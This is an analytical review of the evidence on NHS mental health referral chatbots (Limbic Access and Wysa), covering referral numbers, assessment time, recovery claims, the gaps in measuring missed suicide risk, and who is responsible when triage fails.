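Rollwage and colleagues studied nine services, comparing people who came through the chatbot with people who came by any other route. *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment* (Habicht, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2024) counted referrals to 28 services. The EAG also reviewed Mind Matters' evaluation of its own service and unpublished figures from Wysa.

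| Evaluation | Comparison | Size | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollwage and colleagues | Chatbot and all other routes in the same nine services, November 2021 to August 2022 | 64,862 people, 21,568 through the chatbot | Staff of Limbic and of Everyturn, which runs the services, with university researchers |
| Habicht and colleagues | 14 services before and after they adopted Limbic Access, and 14 services without it | About 129,400 people | Six authors, all affiliated with Limbic |
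| Mind Matters | One service, the year to June 2021 and the year to June 2022 | Its self-referrals and staff surveys | The NHS trust that runs the service |
| Wysa's data | Mostly none | 128,741 referrals started in the largest dataset | Wysa |

In *Correction* (2024), Rollwage, Habicht and colleagues, the nine-service team, added a Limbic employee they had left off the list of authors and updated their statement of interests.

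### More referrals, and from whom

A chatbot can collect thousands of referrals without bringing in anyone new, if the people who use it would otherwise have phoned. To account for this, Habicht and colleagues counted all referrals to each service, by any route, before and after it introduced the chatbot. They made the same comparison for services without it.

The Loh Down on Science's *Bot Therapy*, a radio script about the study, reports that referrals rose 15% in services with the chatbot, more than twice the rise in the others. If services with the chatbot would otherwise have seen the same rise as the others, the chatbot accounts for more than half of the 15%. The EAG put an average service at 11,801 referrals a year, so the chatbot would bring in between about 900 and 1,800 extra people a year.

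The increases were much larger for some minority groups, according to the EAG's report for NICE.

| Group | Change with the chatbot | Change without it |
|---|---|---|
| Asian and Asian British | +39% | +8% |
| Black and Black British | +40% | +4% |
| Non-binary | +179% | −5% |

The percentage rises are much larger than the change in the mix of people a service sees. If all referrals rise by 15% and those from Asian people rise by 39%, a service where Asian people made up 5% of referrals ends up with about 6%. That is still a real gain for people these services have long under-served. The non-binary figure starts from a very small base. About 2% of people who left feedback on the chatbot belonged to a gender minority.

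Some of the rise could also come from better records. The chatbot asks everybody for their gender and ethnicity, whereas a GP's letter may leave them out, so a service might record more non-binary people even if no more of them applied.

The services weren't assigned to the chatbot at random. The researchers checked their result against services with similar recovery rates, waiting times and patient demographics, which rules out some obvious differences. But a service that buys a chatbot may redesign its website or advertise at the same time. The data seem to run from October 2020 to March 2022, when the pandemic was making referrals rise and fall everywhere. The 14 comparison services help account for the pandemic, but not for a new website or advertising.

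Habicht and colleagues also analysed 42,332 comments that people left after using the chatbot. C4TBH's summary of the study, *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment*, mistakenly gives this figure as the number of patients referred to the 28 services. The true number of referrals is about three times as high.

Software sorted the comments into themes and classed 89% as positive, 7% as neutral and 4% as negative. About 42% mentioned that the process was easy, fast or convenient, and about 9% liked not having to deal with a human. People from gender minorities mentioned not having to deal with a human more often than men and women did (12.4% against 8.9%), which fits the idea that some of them had avoided the phone. Asian and Black users didn't mention it significantly more often than White users, so it probably doesn't explain the rise in their referrals. They mentioned "self-realisation",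 presumably recognising that they needed help, more often than White users did (15.2% against 10%), and hope less often.

The comments came from people who had used the chatbot and chose to leave one. They leave out anyone who gave up halfway because the questions upset them, so 89% is probably too high.

A referral is also only a request for care. Wigmore's *City academic authors Nature Medicine article* reports that Jacqueline Sin, a professor of mental health nursing who wrote a commentary on the study, wants research on whether easier access leads to good treatment and good outcomes for everyone.

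The other two sources add a little evidence on access. Mind Matters saw more self-referrals in the year after it introduced Limbic Access, including slightly more outside office hours. It had no comparison service, and its "before" year, July 2020 to June 2021, included two national lockdowns. Wysa reported more referrals from Asian and Asian British people than in a matched group who used an ordinary online form. It also said that over a third of people completed its referral outside office hours and 80% completed it on a phone.

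Wysa's chatbot had a higher completion rate where it was the only way to refer online. There, 117,416 of 128,741 people (91.2%) finished the demographic questions, compared with between 69.1% and 72.5% in three services that also offered an ordinary form. Some people who left the chatbot in those three services may have switched to the form, so the lower rates don't necessarily mean that more people gave up on getting help.

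### Shorter assessments

Rollwage and colleagues found a difference in favour of the chatbot on every outcome they measured, and all the differences were statistically significant.

| Outcome | Chatbot | Other routes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of clinical assessment | 41.6 minutes | 54.4 minutes | 12.7 minutes shorter |
| Wait for assessment | 15.2 days | 17.4 days | 2.2 days shorter |
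| Wait for first treatment session | 75.6 days | 80.6 days | 5 days shorter |
| Dropped out | 21.9% | 26.7% | 4.8 points lower |
| Moved to a more or less intensive treatment | 5.8% | 10.5% | 4.7 points lower |
| Reliable recovery | 58% | 27.4% | 30.6 points higher |

The 12.7-minute reduction in assessment time is the most believable of the large effects because it has an obvious mechanism, but the study can't separate two possible causes. Clinicians who already had the scores may have needed less time. Everyturn also used the chatbot's answers to set appointment lengths, booking shorter slots for people who seemed to have simpler or milder problems. Those assessments would be shorter whether or not the clinician learned anything from the report.

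Among people who used the chatbot, those who filled in the clinical part had assessments averaging 40.6 minutes. The 3% who skipped it averaged 52.8 minutes, almost the same as people who never used the chatbot. This also suggests, but does not prove, that the answers shorten assessments, either by preparing the clinician or by getting the person a shorter slot.

Limbic told the EAG that 8.5 minutes of the saving come from collecting data in advance and 4.2 from better preparation, because its prediction model supplies anxiety questionnaires and suggested problems. The two figures add up to the 12.7 minutes that Rollwage and colleagues measured. But Rollwage and colleagues collected their data before September 2022, and Limbic added the prediction model later, so the model can't have saved 4.2 minutes in that study.

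In the 2022 survey at Mind Matters, 88% of PWPs agreed or partly agreed that the chatbot had shortened their assessments, and half put the saving at 10 to 15 minutes. An administrator said that a referral that didn't come through the chatbot took 20 minutes to process. These are estimates from memory, though they are close to what Rollwage and colleagues measured.

Wysa's figure of 16 to 21 minutes saved per assessment is harder to interpret. It varies with the length of the questionnaire a service chooses, which suggests that Wysa calculated it from the questions clinicians no longer ask. No comparison group supports it. Wysa itself told the EAG that time saved in the assessment isn't always a fair measure of how well such a product works.

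The chatbots don't need to save much time to pay for themselves. An assessment costs the NHS £186 on average, or £3.10 a minute if it lasts an hour. Limbic's highest price is £6.59 per referral, so saving just over two minutes would cover it. Clinicians also spend about two minutes reading the report, which raises the saving needed to about four minutes, still well below the reported 12.7. The EAG calls these savings notional because the clinician's salary stays the same, so the benefit depends on how they use the time.

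Much of the time saved may go to assessing additional people. If an average service takes the 4,800 to 7,400 chatbot referrals a year that the EAG expects and saves 12.7 minutes on each, it frees 1,020 to 1,570 hours. The 900 to 1,800 additional referrals implied by the study of 28 services would need 610 to 1,230 hours of assessment, at 41.6 minutes each. Both estimates assume that everyone referred is assessed. Clinicians could easily be as busy as before, while assessing more people.

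### Shorter waits and fewer drop-outs

The shorter wait for an assessment probably has little to do with artificial intelligence. Everyturn let people book their own appointment at the end of the chatbot conversation, once item 9 and the other scores had determined which kind of assessment they should have. People who skipped the clinical questions couldn't book this way and waited 20.2 days on average, compared with 15 for those who answered. An ordinary web form with a booking calendar might shorten the wait as much.

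Quick booking can also lengthen other people's waits. If a service has a fixed number of slots and chatbot users take the earliest, people who phone get later ones. Part of the 2.2 days would then be waiting time shifted from one group of patients to another. Two experts who answered the EAG's questionnaire disagreed that these tools shorten the wait for an assessment.

Rollwage and colleagues counted people as dropping out if they cancelled an appointment and didn't book another. Chatbot users' lower drop-out rate remained after the researchers adjusted for severity, assessment length and waiting time. Giving the clinical information made no significant difference to drop-out, so they suggest that people may stay because they liked the friendly chatbot. It is at least as likely that people who find the website and finish the conversation were already more determined to have treatment than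 people whose GP sent a letter.

The evaluation uses changes of treatment as a measure of accuracy, because a person who gets the right treatment first shouldn't need to move. This is reasonable, but in stepped care a low rate of changes can also mean that a service is slow to notice when the first treatment has failed. People who gave the clinical information changed treatment about as often as those who didn't (p = 0.86). This doesn't support the idea that better information led to better allocation, though the test was weak because only 153 people without that information had finished treatment.

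### What counts as recovery

NHS Talking Therapies publishes a recovery rate, based only on the questionnaire cut-offs, and a stricter "reliable recovery" rate. A patient whose scores fall from 12 to 9 on the PHQ-9 and from 9 to 7 on the GAD-7 counts as recovered under the first, although changes that small could occur because the patient had a good fortnight.

Reliable recovery also requires a larger change than measurement error would be likely to produce. Rollwage and colleagues used this measure, requiring a drop of at least 6 points on the PHQ-9 and at least 4 on the GAD-7. The person in the example has not reliably recovered, but someone whose PHQ-9 score falls from 16 to 8 and whose GAD-7 score falls from 12 to 6 has. Someone whose PHQ-9 score falls from 24 to 11 has improved a lot but does not count as recovered, because 11 is above the cut-off.

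The recovery rate covers only people who finished treatment. The paper's statistical tests imply that about 6,000 of the 21,568 people who came through the chatbot finished, compared with about 14,300 of the 43,294 others. Many of the rest were still waiting or in treatment when the study ended, and others dropped out or never needed treatment. The 58% recovery rate for chatbot users therefore means that about 3,500 people recovered, or one in six of those who used it.

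### Why the recovery gap is too large to believe

It would be extraordinary if patients were more than twice as likely to recover after using a different kind of referral form. Everyone in the study got the same therapies from the same services. The chatbot affected only what happened before the first appointment and how long that appointment lasted.

People chose their own route, or a GP chose it for them, and the researchers could adjust for few differences between the groups. They had no data on age, gender, ethnicity or previous treatment for anyone outside the chatbot group, because Everyturn withheld it to protect anonymity. For the main comparison they adjusted for severity, measured by the level of treatment each person was assigned. This measure is crude, since two people on guided self-help can be 10 points apart on the PHQ-9. Staff also assign the level after the assessment, so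 the chatbot's report may have influenced it.

The groups could differ in many other ways. People who refer themselves online may be younger, be employed, read English easily or have had their problem for a shorter time. They have also chosen to seek therapy themselves. The comparison group mixes people who phoned or filled in a web form with people referred by a GP or other professional. Comparing the chatbot with the web form alone would have been fairer.

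Still, selection would have to be very strong to explain all of a 30-point gap in recovery rates. Suppose the chatbot has no effect and there are two kinds of patient, one with a 65% chance of recovery and the other with a 20% chance. To produce the observed rates, 84% of chatbot users would have to be the first kind, compared with 16% of everyone else. Such extreme sorting seems unlikely when both groups have similar conditions and go to the same services.

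The comparison group's rate looks odd. Across both groups, Everyturn's reliable recovery rate was about 36%. In a 2022 preprint, the same team reported an average of between 47% and 49% for NHS services on the same measure. So the chatbot group did somewhat better than the national average, and the comparison group did far worse. Missing final questionnaires could have this effect, as could including people who started below the cut-offs and so had little room to improve. The researchers don't explain in the article how they handled either.

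Some people used the chatbot but skipped the clinical questions, so their clinicians received roughly what any brief referral contains. Of these people, 46.9% recovered, which is 19.5 points above the comparison group, a gap the clinical information cannot explain. Among those who answered the questions, 58.7% recovered. Even if the information caused the whole difference between these two groups, it would account for about 12 of the 30 points separating chatbot users from the comparison group. The 12-point figure is uncertain because it rests on the 153 people who skipped the questions and finished treatment. The researchers acknowledge that people who skip the questions may have less time or find the subject harder to face, and either could affect how therapy goes.

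The main reply to the charge of selection bias is a separate study, released as a preprint in 2022. It used public NHS statistics for 18 services, run by four providers, that had adopted Limbic Access. Their reliable recovery rate rose from 47.1% to 48.9% after they adopted the chatbot, while the rate in other services fell from 48.3% to 46.9%. Compared with services that had similar starting rates and patient numbers, the improvement was about three percentage points. The argument is that the rate for the whole service wouldn't have changed if the chatbot had merely attracted people who would have recovered anyway.

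The preprint's result is good evidence that the chatbot may have some effect, but it does little to support the 30-point gap. About 30% of the people who finished treatment at Everyturn had come through the chatbot. If it had raised their recovery rate from 27.4% to 58%, Everyturn's overall rate would have risen by about nine points. The preprint found a rise of about three points. Its estimate avoids the problem of people choosing their own route, and three points is a plausible effect for a better-prepared first appointment.

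Even an estimate of three points may be too high, because services that buy a chatbot early may also be improving in other ways, and the preprint had no data on individual patients. The team considers this unlikely because a difference in culture would affect the general level of recovery rather than cause a change when the chatbot launched. But a new manager or extra funding could lead to both the purchase and the improvement.

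### Results for a version that services no longer use

Both peer-reviewed studies evaluated the Class I version of Limbic Access, which did not yet have the prediction model. The EAG pointed out to NICE that Limbic's data on the current Class IIa version compare it only with the older version, not with a phone call, a GP's letter or a web form.

The older chatbot seems to do better than other routes, subject to the doubts above. The newer chatbot seems to do at least as well as the older one, and the EAG thought the interim results supported this. Combining these findings to compare the newer chatbot with other routes is reasonable for assessment time, because the newer version still collects everything the older one did. It is less safe for recovery, because the older chatbot's advantage there is so uncertain. The newer version also shows clinicians a suggested diagnosis, which could help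 or mislead them in ways that studies of the older one could not detect.

### The registered trials

When the EAG reported in March 2025, four further studies were under way, all sponsored by one of the two companies.

| Study | Design | Comparison | Planned size | Due to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCT05495126 (Limbic) | Randomised trial | Limbic Access with and without the prediction model | 5,030 | December 2024 |
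| NCT05678764 (Limbic) | Observational, continuing the nine-service study | Limbic Access and other kinds of self-referral | 300,000 | December 2025 |
| Mind Matters (Limbic) | Observational | Limbic Access with and without the prediction model | Data on 3,715 by early 2025 | Not given |
| ISRCTN10327977 (Wysa) | Randomised trial | Wysa's products and other referral methods | 100 | July 2025 |

Limbic's randomised trial avoids the selection problem in testing whether the model adds anything, but everybody in the trial uses a chatbot, so it can't show whether having one is better than not having one. Its main outcomes are changes in depression and anxiety scores, changes of diagnosis, assessment length and waiting time. The preliminary result that Limbic gave the EAG was that more anxiety disorders were detected, which doesn't show that patients got better.

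The 300,000-person study improves on the earlier design by dropping GP referrals from the comparison. Its large sample makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct the remaining bias.

Wysa's trial is the only one of the four that randomises people between a chatbot and other ways of referring. Its 100 participants are enough to detect a moderate difference in the length of assessments, its main outcome for the referral tool. If assessment times typically vary by about 15 minutes either side of the average, 50 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of eight or nine minutes. The trial is far too small to detect a similar effect on recovery to the one in the 2022 preprint. Detecting a rise from 47% to 50%, which is about that size, would take around 4,350 people in each group who had finished treatment. Wysa's trial also tests the referral tool as the first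 part of a package with the company's therapy products, so any later difference in outcomes might come from the therapy products.

A trial large enough to measure recovery would be easier to run if it randomised services rather than patients. NHS England could ask services about to buy a chatbot to start using it on randomly chosen dates, several months apart, and compare those that start early with those still waiting. The NHS already publishes monthly recovery rates for every service, and patients could still choose whichever route they liked.

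## What the evaluations report about missed risk

When NICE planned its assessment of the chatbots, it did not ask the EAG to look at the share of people in danger whom the software failed to flag. It listed 13 outcomes, plus costs. Five of the outcomes concern accuracy and acceptability, such as data quality and how many people finish a referral, four concern staff time, and four concern the experience of people who refer themselves.

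The "Risk management" passage in the planning document covers privacy, data security and keeping the questionnaires valid, not missed risk. Limbic could have covered missed risk under the accuracy of the clinical assessment, but there it reported figures on diagnosis, changes of treatment and how well prepared clinicians felt. One of the experts who filled in the EAG's questionnaire raised the subject when asked for concerns the questions hadn't covered, naming the way the AI handles risky remarks from clients.

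NICE also ended the assessment period at the end of the first appointment. The period covers the wait, when an unread flag can lead to a lot of harm, but nothing after the appointment. Suppose someone tells the chatbot that they have no suicidal thoughts, repeats this to a clinician who is short of time, and attempts suicide a fortnight later. The chatbot and the clinician both missed the danger, but the attempt falls outside the period. The EAG's rules for choosing evidence likewise excluded any outcome after the first assessment, including deaths.

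### What the researchers counted

The table sets out what the main pieces of evidence measured, based on the nine-service article and the EAG's descriptions of the rest.

| Evidence | What it measured | Closest it comes to missed risk |
|---|---|---|
| Rollwage and colleagues, nine services | Assessment length, two waiting times, drop-out, changes of treatment, recovery | Staff used item 9 when deciding which assessment to offer |
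| Habicht and colleagues, 28 services | Number of referrals, users' comments | Nothing |
| Mind Matters | Self-referrals, staff time and opinion, users' feedback | "Responsiveness for early stages of risk" was on its list of measures |
| Limbic's usability tests | Opinions of users and clinicians, accuracy of diagnosis | Nothing |
| Limbic's feedback report | Users' rating of the referral process | Some users wrote that they needed a person immediately |
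| Wysa's data | Completion, satisfaction, time saved, costs | Completion rates |

The main text of Rollwage and colleagues' article gives no count of missed risk, crisis contacts, self-harm or deaths. Most of these events would not show up in its six outcomes either. The recovery and treatment-change rates cover only people who finished treatment, so a death during treatment would not lower the recovery rate. Judging by its statistical test, the drop-out rate covers only the roughly 33,270 people who started treatment.

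The test on assessment length uses all 64,862 people in the study, which suggests that the researchers included only people who had an assessment. If so, the data leave out anyone who died, went into hospital or gave up while waiting for one. That could be a large group, since the researchers report that 31% of referrals across England in 2021–22 left the waiting list before treatment began.

Mind Matters came closest to studying missed risk, but the EAG's summary of results for NICE has no finding under "responsiveness for early stages of risk". The service would have struggled to show a change anyway, because it had recorded only the number of self-referrals before it introduced the chatbot.

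NICE blacked out some of Limbic's evidence as confidential. The surrounding text shows that these passages cover topics such as how clear the questions were and how clinicians saw the information. An unpublished figure for missed risk might exist, but nothing in the EAG's account suggests that one does.

### What "no harms" can mean

In its overview for the committee, NICE wrote that none of the clinical evidence "identified any harms to clinicians or service users". The EAG wrote in its own report that it had found no evidence quantifying the potential harms. The EAG's wording is better because a reader could take NICE's to mean that researchers looked for harm and found none, when hardly any of them had looked.

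Even a proper search that found no harm would leave some doubt about the true rate. Suppose Rollwage and colleagues had followed up all 21,568 chatbot users and none had come to harm. If the true rate of harm is *p*, the chance of seeing no cases among *n* people is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 ÷ *n* (the "rule of three"). The researchers could then have said with 95% confidence that the true rate was below 3 ÷ 21,568, or about one person in 7,200.

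That would be a useful finding, but nobody can claim it, because the researchers did not follow people up for harm. The calculation also assumes that a service hears about every suicide attempt among its patients. If it learns of only a quarter of them, a record with no attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to 5.6 in 10,000. If only the 6,000 or so chatbot users who finished treatment had been followed up, the upper limit would be about 5 in 10,000, and it would apply to the people least likely to have come to harm.

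A true count of zero suicide attempts is also very unlikely. In the American study of item 9 by Simon and colleagues, about 0.93 in every 1,000 questionnaires were followed by a suicide attempt within 30 days. At that rate, 20 of the 21,568 chatbot users would have attempted suicide within a month of referring themselves, and about eight of them would have answered "not at all" to item 9. English self-referrers may be at lower risk than those patients. But even at a quarter of the American rate, the chance of no attempts is below 1%, so an evaluation of this size that reports no attempts almost certainly did not count them.

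Deaths are rarer, so finding none would be weaker evidence that the chatbot worked. The American figures imply an average of between one and two deaths by suicide within a month among 21,568 people. At that rate, there would be about a one-in-four chance of no deaths, however well or badly the chatbot worked.

These rates divide by everyone who used the chatbot, not only the people in danger, so they don't measure the risk flag's sensitivity. If 20 people went on to attempt suicide and the software had flagged all 20, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. How precisely a study can estimate missed risk depends on the number of such cases, and a study needs many users to find even a few.

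### People who never reach a clinician

Some people who start a referral drop out of the figures. Where Wysa's chatbot was offered alongside an ordinary web form, 69.1% to 72.5% of people finished the demographic questions, so more than a quarter left before it asked them about suicide. Those who didn't switch to the form may have closed the page and done nothing more.

Where the chatbot was the only way to refer online, about 9% of people left at the referral stage. In two services, 85% and 90% of people completed the clinical questions. Based on these rates, roughly 18 to 22 of every 100 people who start would never finish the risk questions, though the estimate is uncertain because the rates come from different services. People who complete only the demographic part have still sent a referral and should get an assessment, whereas those who leave earlier may not have given a phone number.

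In the nine-service study of Limbic, 97% of people who sent a referral filled in the clinical part. This completion rate excludes anyone who closed the chatbot before it had enough details to submit a referral.

Other people finish the conversation but are directed elsewhere. Limbic Access checks age and location first, so it redirects these people before asking whether they are safe. A 15-year-old with a suicide plan would get the same response as one worried about exams, and would see crisis numbers only if the message gives them to everyone.

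The expert who reported that one service's chatbot had redirected 664 people counted it as a saving that clinicians no longer had to write 664 letters. According to the EAG's report for NICE, a service that turns somebody down normally writes to both them and their GP. If the chatbot's redirections don't produce a letter, the GP won't learn that their patient asked for help. A short automatic message, sent with the person's agreement, would let the GP know at little cost.

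NICE's committee found a lack of evidence about the effect on people who couldn't access the service or were referred elsewhere. The clinical experts told the committee that the software should focus on collecting information about risk and shouldn't exclude people before an assessment. The companies replied that their technologies do not automatically exclude anyone.

This reply is hard to reconcile with the companies' own product descriptions. Wysa gives people "immediate alternative signposting" if their age or GP location makes them ineligible, and a diagram in the article on Limbic Access shows the chatbot directing ineligible people out of the service. The companies may have meant, perhaps correctly, that the software never turns anyone away because of their symptoms, or that a person can still phone. But someone who has just worked up the courage to ask for help may well take the message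 as a refusal.

The committee concluded that the technologies are low risk to use while services collect more evidence, partly because users reported high satisfaction. Satisfaction has little bearing on missed risk. Most of the ratings came from people who had just completed a referral, and people whose risk the software missed have no way of knowing it. When the committee listed the gaps in the evidence, it asked for the sensitivity and specificity of problem descriptors but not of risk flags.

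Of 17,931 users who rated Limbic's referral process, 0.8% (about 143 people) called it unhelpful and wrote that they needed immediate human attention. Another 4.9% (about 880) wanted more information or support. Limbic told NICE that its chatbot had processed over 350,000 referrals. If 0.8% of all those people felt the same way, there would be about 2,800 of them, but people who leave feedback may not be typical, so the real number could be much higher or lower.

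Some of the 143 may just have been annoyed at having to talk to a machine. Others may have been in crisis, in which case their feedback disclosed risk, whether or not anyone read it that way. Limbic could check how many of them the software flagged, how many triggered a crisis alert, and how soon staff phoned them. This would be an easy first test of the risk flag, although it would only cover people who openly asked for help. The EAG's summary doesn't mention any such check.

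### What incident reports might show

A single missed case would most likely come to light in a coroner's report, a trust's incident review or its board papers. The EAG searched research databases, company websites and the reference lists of studies, and asked the companies for data, but this search would be unlikely to find an incident review. The EAG accepted letters and opinions about potential harms but excluded anything that was only anecdotal, so it might well have excluded a clinician's account of one patient.

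A single web search found no report linking the Limbic Access chatbot to a case of missed risk or a safety incident. The search did not cover coroners' reports, board papers, Wysa, Censeo or services outside England, so such a report may still exist.

The EAG's account of the submissions from Limbic and Wysa includes no sensitivity figure for their risk flags. Psyomics says that Censeo flags suicidality, self-harm, impulsive behaviour and severe trauma for urgent attention. It sent the EAG some data, but these came from secondary care, where patients are generally more unwell, and the EAG left the data out of its main review.

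Even a thorough search of incident reviews might not settle the question, because trusts often can't publish the details. HSJ, a trade journal for health service managers, reported on a review of "unexpected" deaths in the talking therapy service at Tees, Esk and Wear Valleys, a mental health trust in northern England. Eight of 13 deaths went to serious incident reviews, and six were suspected suicides. When HSJ asked for the findings, the trust said that linking any single issue to a particular death could identify the person. A review could therefore find that a patient's referral had come with a reassuring risk level without that finding becoming public.

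### How to measure missed risk

To measure missed risk, researchers would need to have a clinician interview people the software did not flag and to check records to find out who later came to harm. They would need both methods because each makes up for a weakness in the other.

A clinician who hasn't seen the chatbot's report phones a random sample of people the chatbot didn't flag and asks about suicidal thoughts, plans, intent, means and past attempts. The call list should also include some people who were flagged, so that the clinician can't assume everyone on it is safe. The calls should take place within a day or two of the referral, because otherwise the researchers couldn't distinguish danger the chatbot missed from danger that arose during the wait. If someone is in danger, the clinician helps them straight away, as in any other assessment.

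The sample has to be large because few unflagged people are in danger. In the earlier illustration, where the flag had a sensitivity of 80%, 40 of the 8,860 unflagged people were in danger, or about one in 220. The table shows what 20-minute interviews would reveal about this chatbot if they found roughly the expected number of missed cases.

| Unflagged people interviewed | Missed cases found | Sensitivity could plausibly be | Time on calls |
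|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2 | 56% to 97% | 167 hours |
| 1,500 | 7 | 65% to 91% | 500 hours |
| 3,000 | 14 | 70% to 88% | 1,000 hours |

With 500 interviews, the researchers could hardly tell an excellent flag from a poor one. The 3,000 interviews would take about a year of one psychological wellbeing practitioner's time with patients, which is feasible for a national study but not for a single service.

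The researchers could reduce the number by interviewing more of the people the software is most likely to have missed. These might include people who scored high on the rest of the PHQ-9 but answered "not at all" to item 9, people who left the text box blank, and people whose records mention past self-harm. The researchers would then weight the results so that these people count in proportion to their share of referrals.

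People who hid their suicidal thoughts from the chatbot may also hide them from a stranger interviewing them by phone, and those who don't pick up may be in more danger than those who do. The researchers should report unanswered calls as unknown, not as safe.

The record check avoids both problems. An NHS body would take every referral, including unfinished and redirected ones where the person left enough details, and match it to emergency department visits for self-harm, hospital admissions, contacts with crisis teams and registered deaths. It would have to wait before counting deaths, since in England a suicide usually isn't registered until after an inquest. For each case of serious harm, the researchers would then go back to the referral and sort it into one of these groups:

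- The person never answered the questions about risk.
- The person answered them and the software raised no flag.
- The software raised a flag and nobody acted on it in time.
- Staff responded to the flag promptly, but the person came to harm anyway.

The groups need different remedies. A service with many people in the second group needs better questions or a lower threshold, but changing the software would not help those in the third. To sort people this way, the service would have to log when staff opened each alert, and keep that log from the start.

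If staff phone a flagged person and prevent an attempt, the flag looks like a false alarm in the records. The records also make people look safe if they were in great danger but didn't harm themselves, or if they harmed themselves but never sought treatment. The interviews can identify both groups.

One dataset may already be large enough for a first estimate of the flag's sensitivity. Limbic's *Evaluation of a Conversational Information Collection Tool to Access Talk Therapy* followed the nine-service study, and its registry entry now lists it as completed with 104,874 patients, about a third of the 300,000 planned. Its main outcomes are symptom scores and the length of assessments, so it was not designed to measure safety. But at the American rate, about 98 of these patients would have attempted suicide within a month of referral. If a third of them had used the chatbot, as in the earlier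 study, that would be about 33 attempts, enough to estimate the flag's sensitivity to within about 17 percentage points. Limbic couldn't make this estimate alone if its data are anonymous, but the NHS services that hold the patients' identities could.

### The same test for phone calls and GP letters

A missed-risk figure for the chatbot alone could mislead people into thinking that other routes are safer. GP letters and phone referrals can leave out suicide, and nobody counts the people who hang up while on hold. The six suspected suicides at Tees, Esk and Wear Valleys probably show what can happen without a chatbot. The trust's talking therapy service assessed 11,839 people in the year to September 2020, before the period that Limbic's published studies cover. If all six were among those people, the rate was about five in 10,000. The deaths may span a longer period, and HSJ reported on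 the service because of them, so this rate is no guide to a typical service.

The record check should therefore cover every route and use the same definition of caught risk for each. A referral would count as having caught the risk if it contained any sign of danger that a clinician could have acted on before the appointment, such as a risk flag, a line in a GP's letter or a note of a phone call.

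The groups would still differ. At Everyturn, people who came through the chatbot had slightly milder problems, with an average treatment step of 1.5 against 1.69 for everyone else. They would probably come to harm less often even if the chatbot did nothing for their safety. Comparing the share of serious cases detected through each route would be fairer than comparing rates of harm, because it depends less on how many people in each group were in danger.

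If the chatbot identified 61% of the people who attempt suicide within a month, as item 9 alone did in the American study, and phone calls and letters identified 40%, researchers would need about 88 attempts in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That means roughly 94,000 referrals by each route. A single service could not run a study that large, but a national one could, because NHS Talking Therapies receives about 1.8 million referrals a year.

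Such a study would still leave out one possible benefit of the chatbot. If the chatbot brings in people who would never have phoned or seen a GP, a flag that misses four in ten of those in danger still finds six who would not have been found through any other referral route. To measure this benefit, researchers would have to compare self-harm and deaths across the whole local population, not only among people referred, before and after services adopted a chatbot.

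## Who is responsible when the triage is wrong

Three parties share responsibility for a referral that comes through a chatbot. The company has to show that its product is safe to sell, the NHS service has to show that it uses the product safely, and the clinician is responsible for the assessment.

| Who | What they must do | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Limbic | Hold a Class IIa medical device mark and keep a clinical safety case under the NHS standard DCB0129 | An approved body, and the services that buy the product |
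| Wysa | Declare that its product meets the Class I rules and keep a safety case under DCB0129 | The services that buy the product |
| The NHS service | Assess its own use of the product under a second standard, DCB0160 | Its own clinical safety officer |
| The clinician | Assess the patient with reasonable care | Supervisor, employer and professional register |

### What a device class shows

In Great Britain, software that a company sells for a medical purpose usually counts as a medical device, and its class determines how much checking it gets before sale. For Class I, the company checks its own product against the legal requirements, declares that it complies, and registers it with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). For Class IIa, an approved body must also examine the company's quality system and technical documents, and audit the company regularly. Approved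 bodies are independent organisations that the MHRA appoints and supervises.

NICE told its committee that Limbic Access was the only one of the products that the MHRA had externally audited. This is probably a mistake, because the MHRA supervises the approved bodies that audit devices but doesn't normally certify devices itself. Med-Tech News, a trade publication, named the auditor as SGS, an inspection company that acts as an approved body, and Limbic also credits an approved body.

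According to Med-Tech News, SGS reviewed evidence from more than 60,000 referrals. The results Med-Tech News lists, such as 12.7 minutes saved per assessment, match the nine-service study by Rollwage and colleagues, which covered the version without the prediction model. Part of the evidence behind the Class IIa mark seems to come from that simpler version, although Limbic also prepared tests of the model's accuracy for the audit. Approved bodies don't usually publish their assessments, so outsiders can't tell whether SGS examined how many people in danger the risk flag misses.

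NICE's papers explain why the two products are in different classes. Under the older European directive, on which British rules are still based, software that processes patient data to aid diagnosis is Class I. It probably becomes Class IIa if the company's claims or research imply that it could diagnose directly, or if typical users commonly rely on it to do so. Limbic Access predicts people's likely problems, which Wysa's assistant doesn't do. Both products look for signs of suicide risk, and missing a suicide plan is equally dangerous in either, but only Limbic Access needed an outside audit.

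The EU has since replaced the directive with a stricter regulation, which puts software in Class IIa if it provides information that people use to decide on diagnosis or treatment. Wysa's assistant might well fall under that rule, because one service used its answers to decide how long an assessment to offer.

### Two safety cases for one product

DCB0129 covers the manufacture of health software, and DCB0160 covers its deployment and use. Both require a registered clinician to lead the work as clinical safety officer. The officer's team lists the ways the software could harm a patient and estimates how likely and serious each one is. The team then adds controls, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and records the reasoning in a safety case.

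One obvious hazard of a referral chatbot is that it fails to flag someone with a suicide plan. The company might list clinician review of every referral as its control. But if an administrator screens referrals and no clinician reads them until the appointment, that control doesn't exist during the wait. The service should identify this gap in its own safety case and replace the control, for example by having a clinician read a daily list of new referrals. If the service copies the company's safety case without checking it against its own procedures, both safety cases will look complete even though no clinician is reviewing referrals during the wait.

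One clinical expert told NICE's committee that companies are responsible for managing clinical risk through this assurance process. But companies can't manage all of the risk, because they don't control who reads an alert on a Friday night. The experts also said that safety assurance can cost a significant amount. NICE's list of costs to consider included DCB0129 but not DCB0160, although services have to do the work for DCB0160.

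### What the clinician answers for

Psychological wellbeing practitioner (PWP) isn't a legally protected title, unlike "registered nurse" or "clinical psychologist". PWPs join a register run by the British Psychological Society or the British Association for Behavioural and Cognitive Psychotherapies, and NHS Talking Therapies services are supposed to employ registered staff. Either body can remove a PWP from its register after a complaint. Removal would probably end their career in these services, but it wouldn't stop them using the title in private practice.

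A patient suing over a negligent assessment would normally sue the employer, which is liable for its staff's negligence at work. The court would ask whether the clinician had followed a practice that a responsible body of fellow professionals would accept, and whether that practice was logically defensible. English courts don't lower the standard for inexperience, so a newly qualified PWP must meet the standard expected of anyone in the post.

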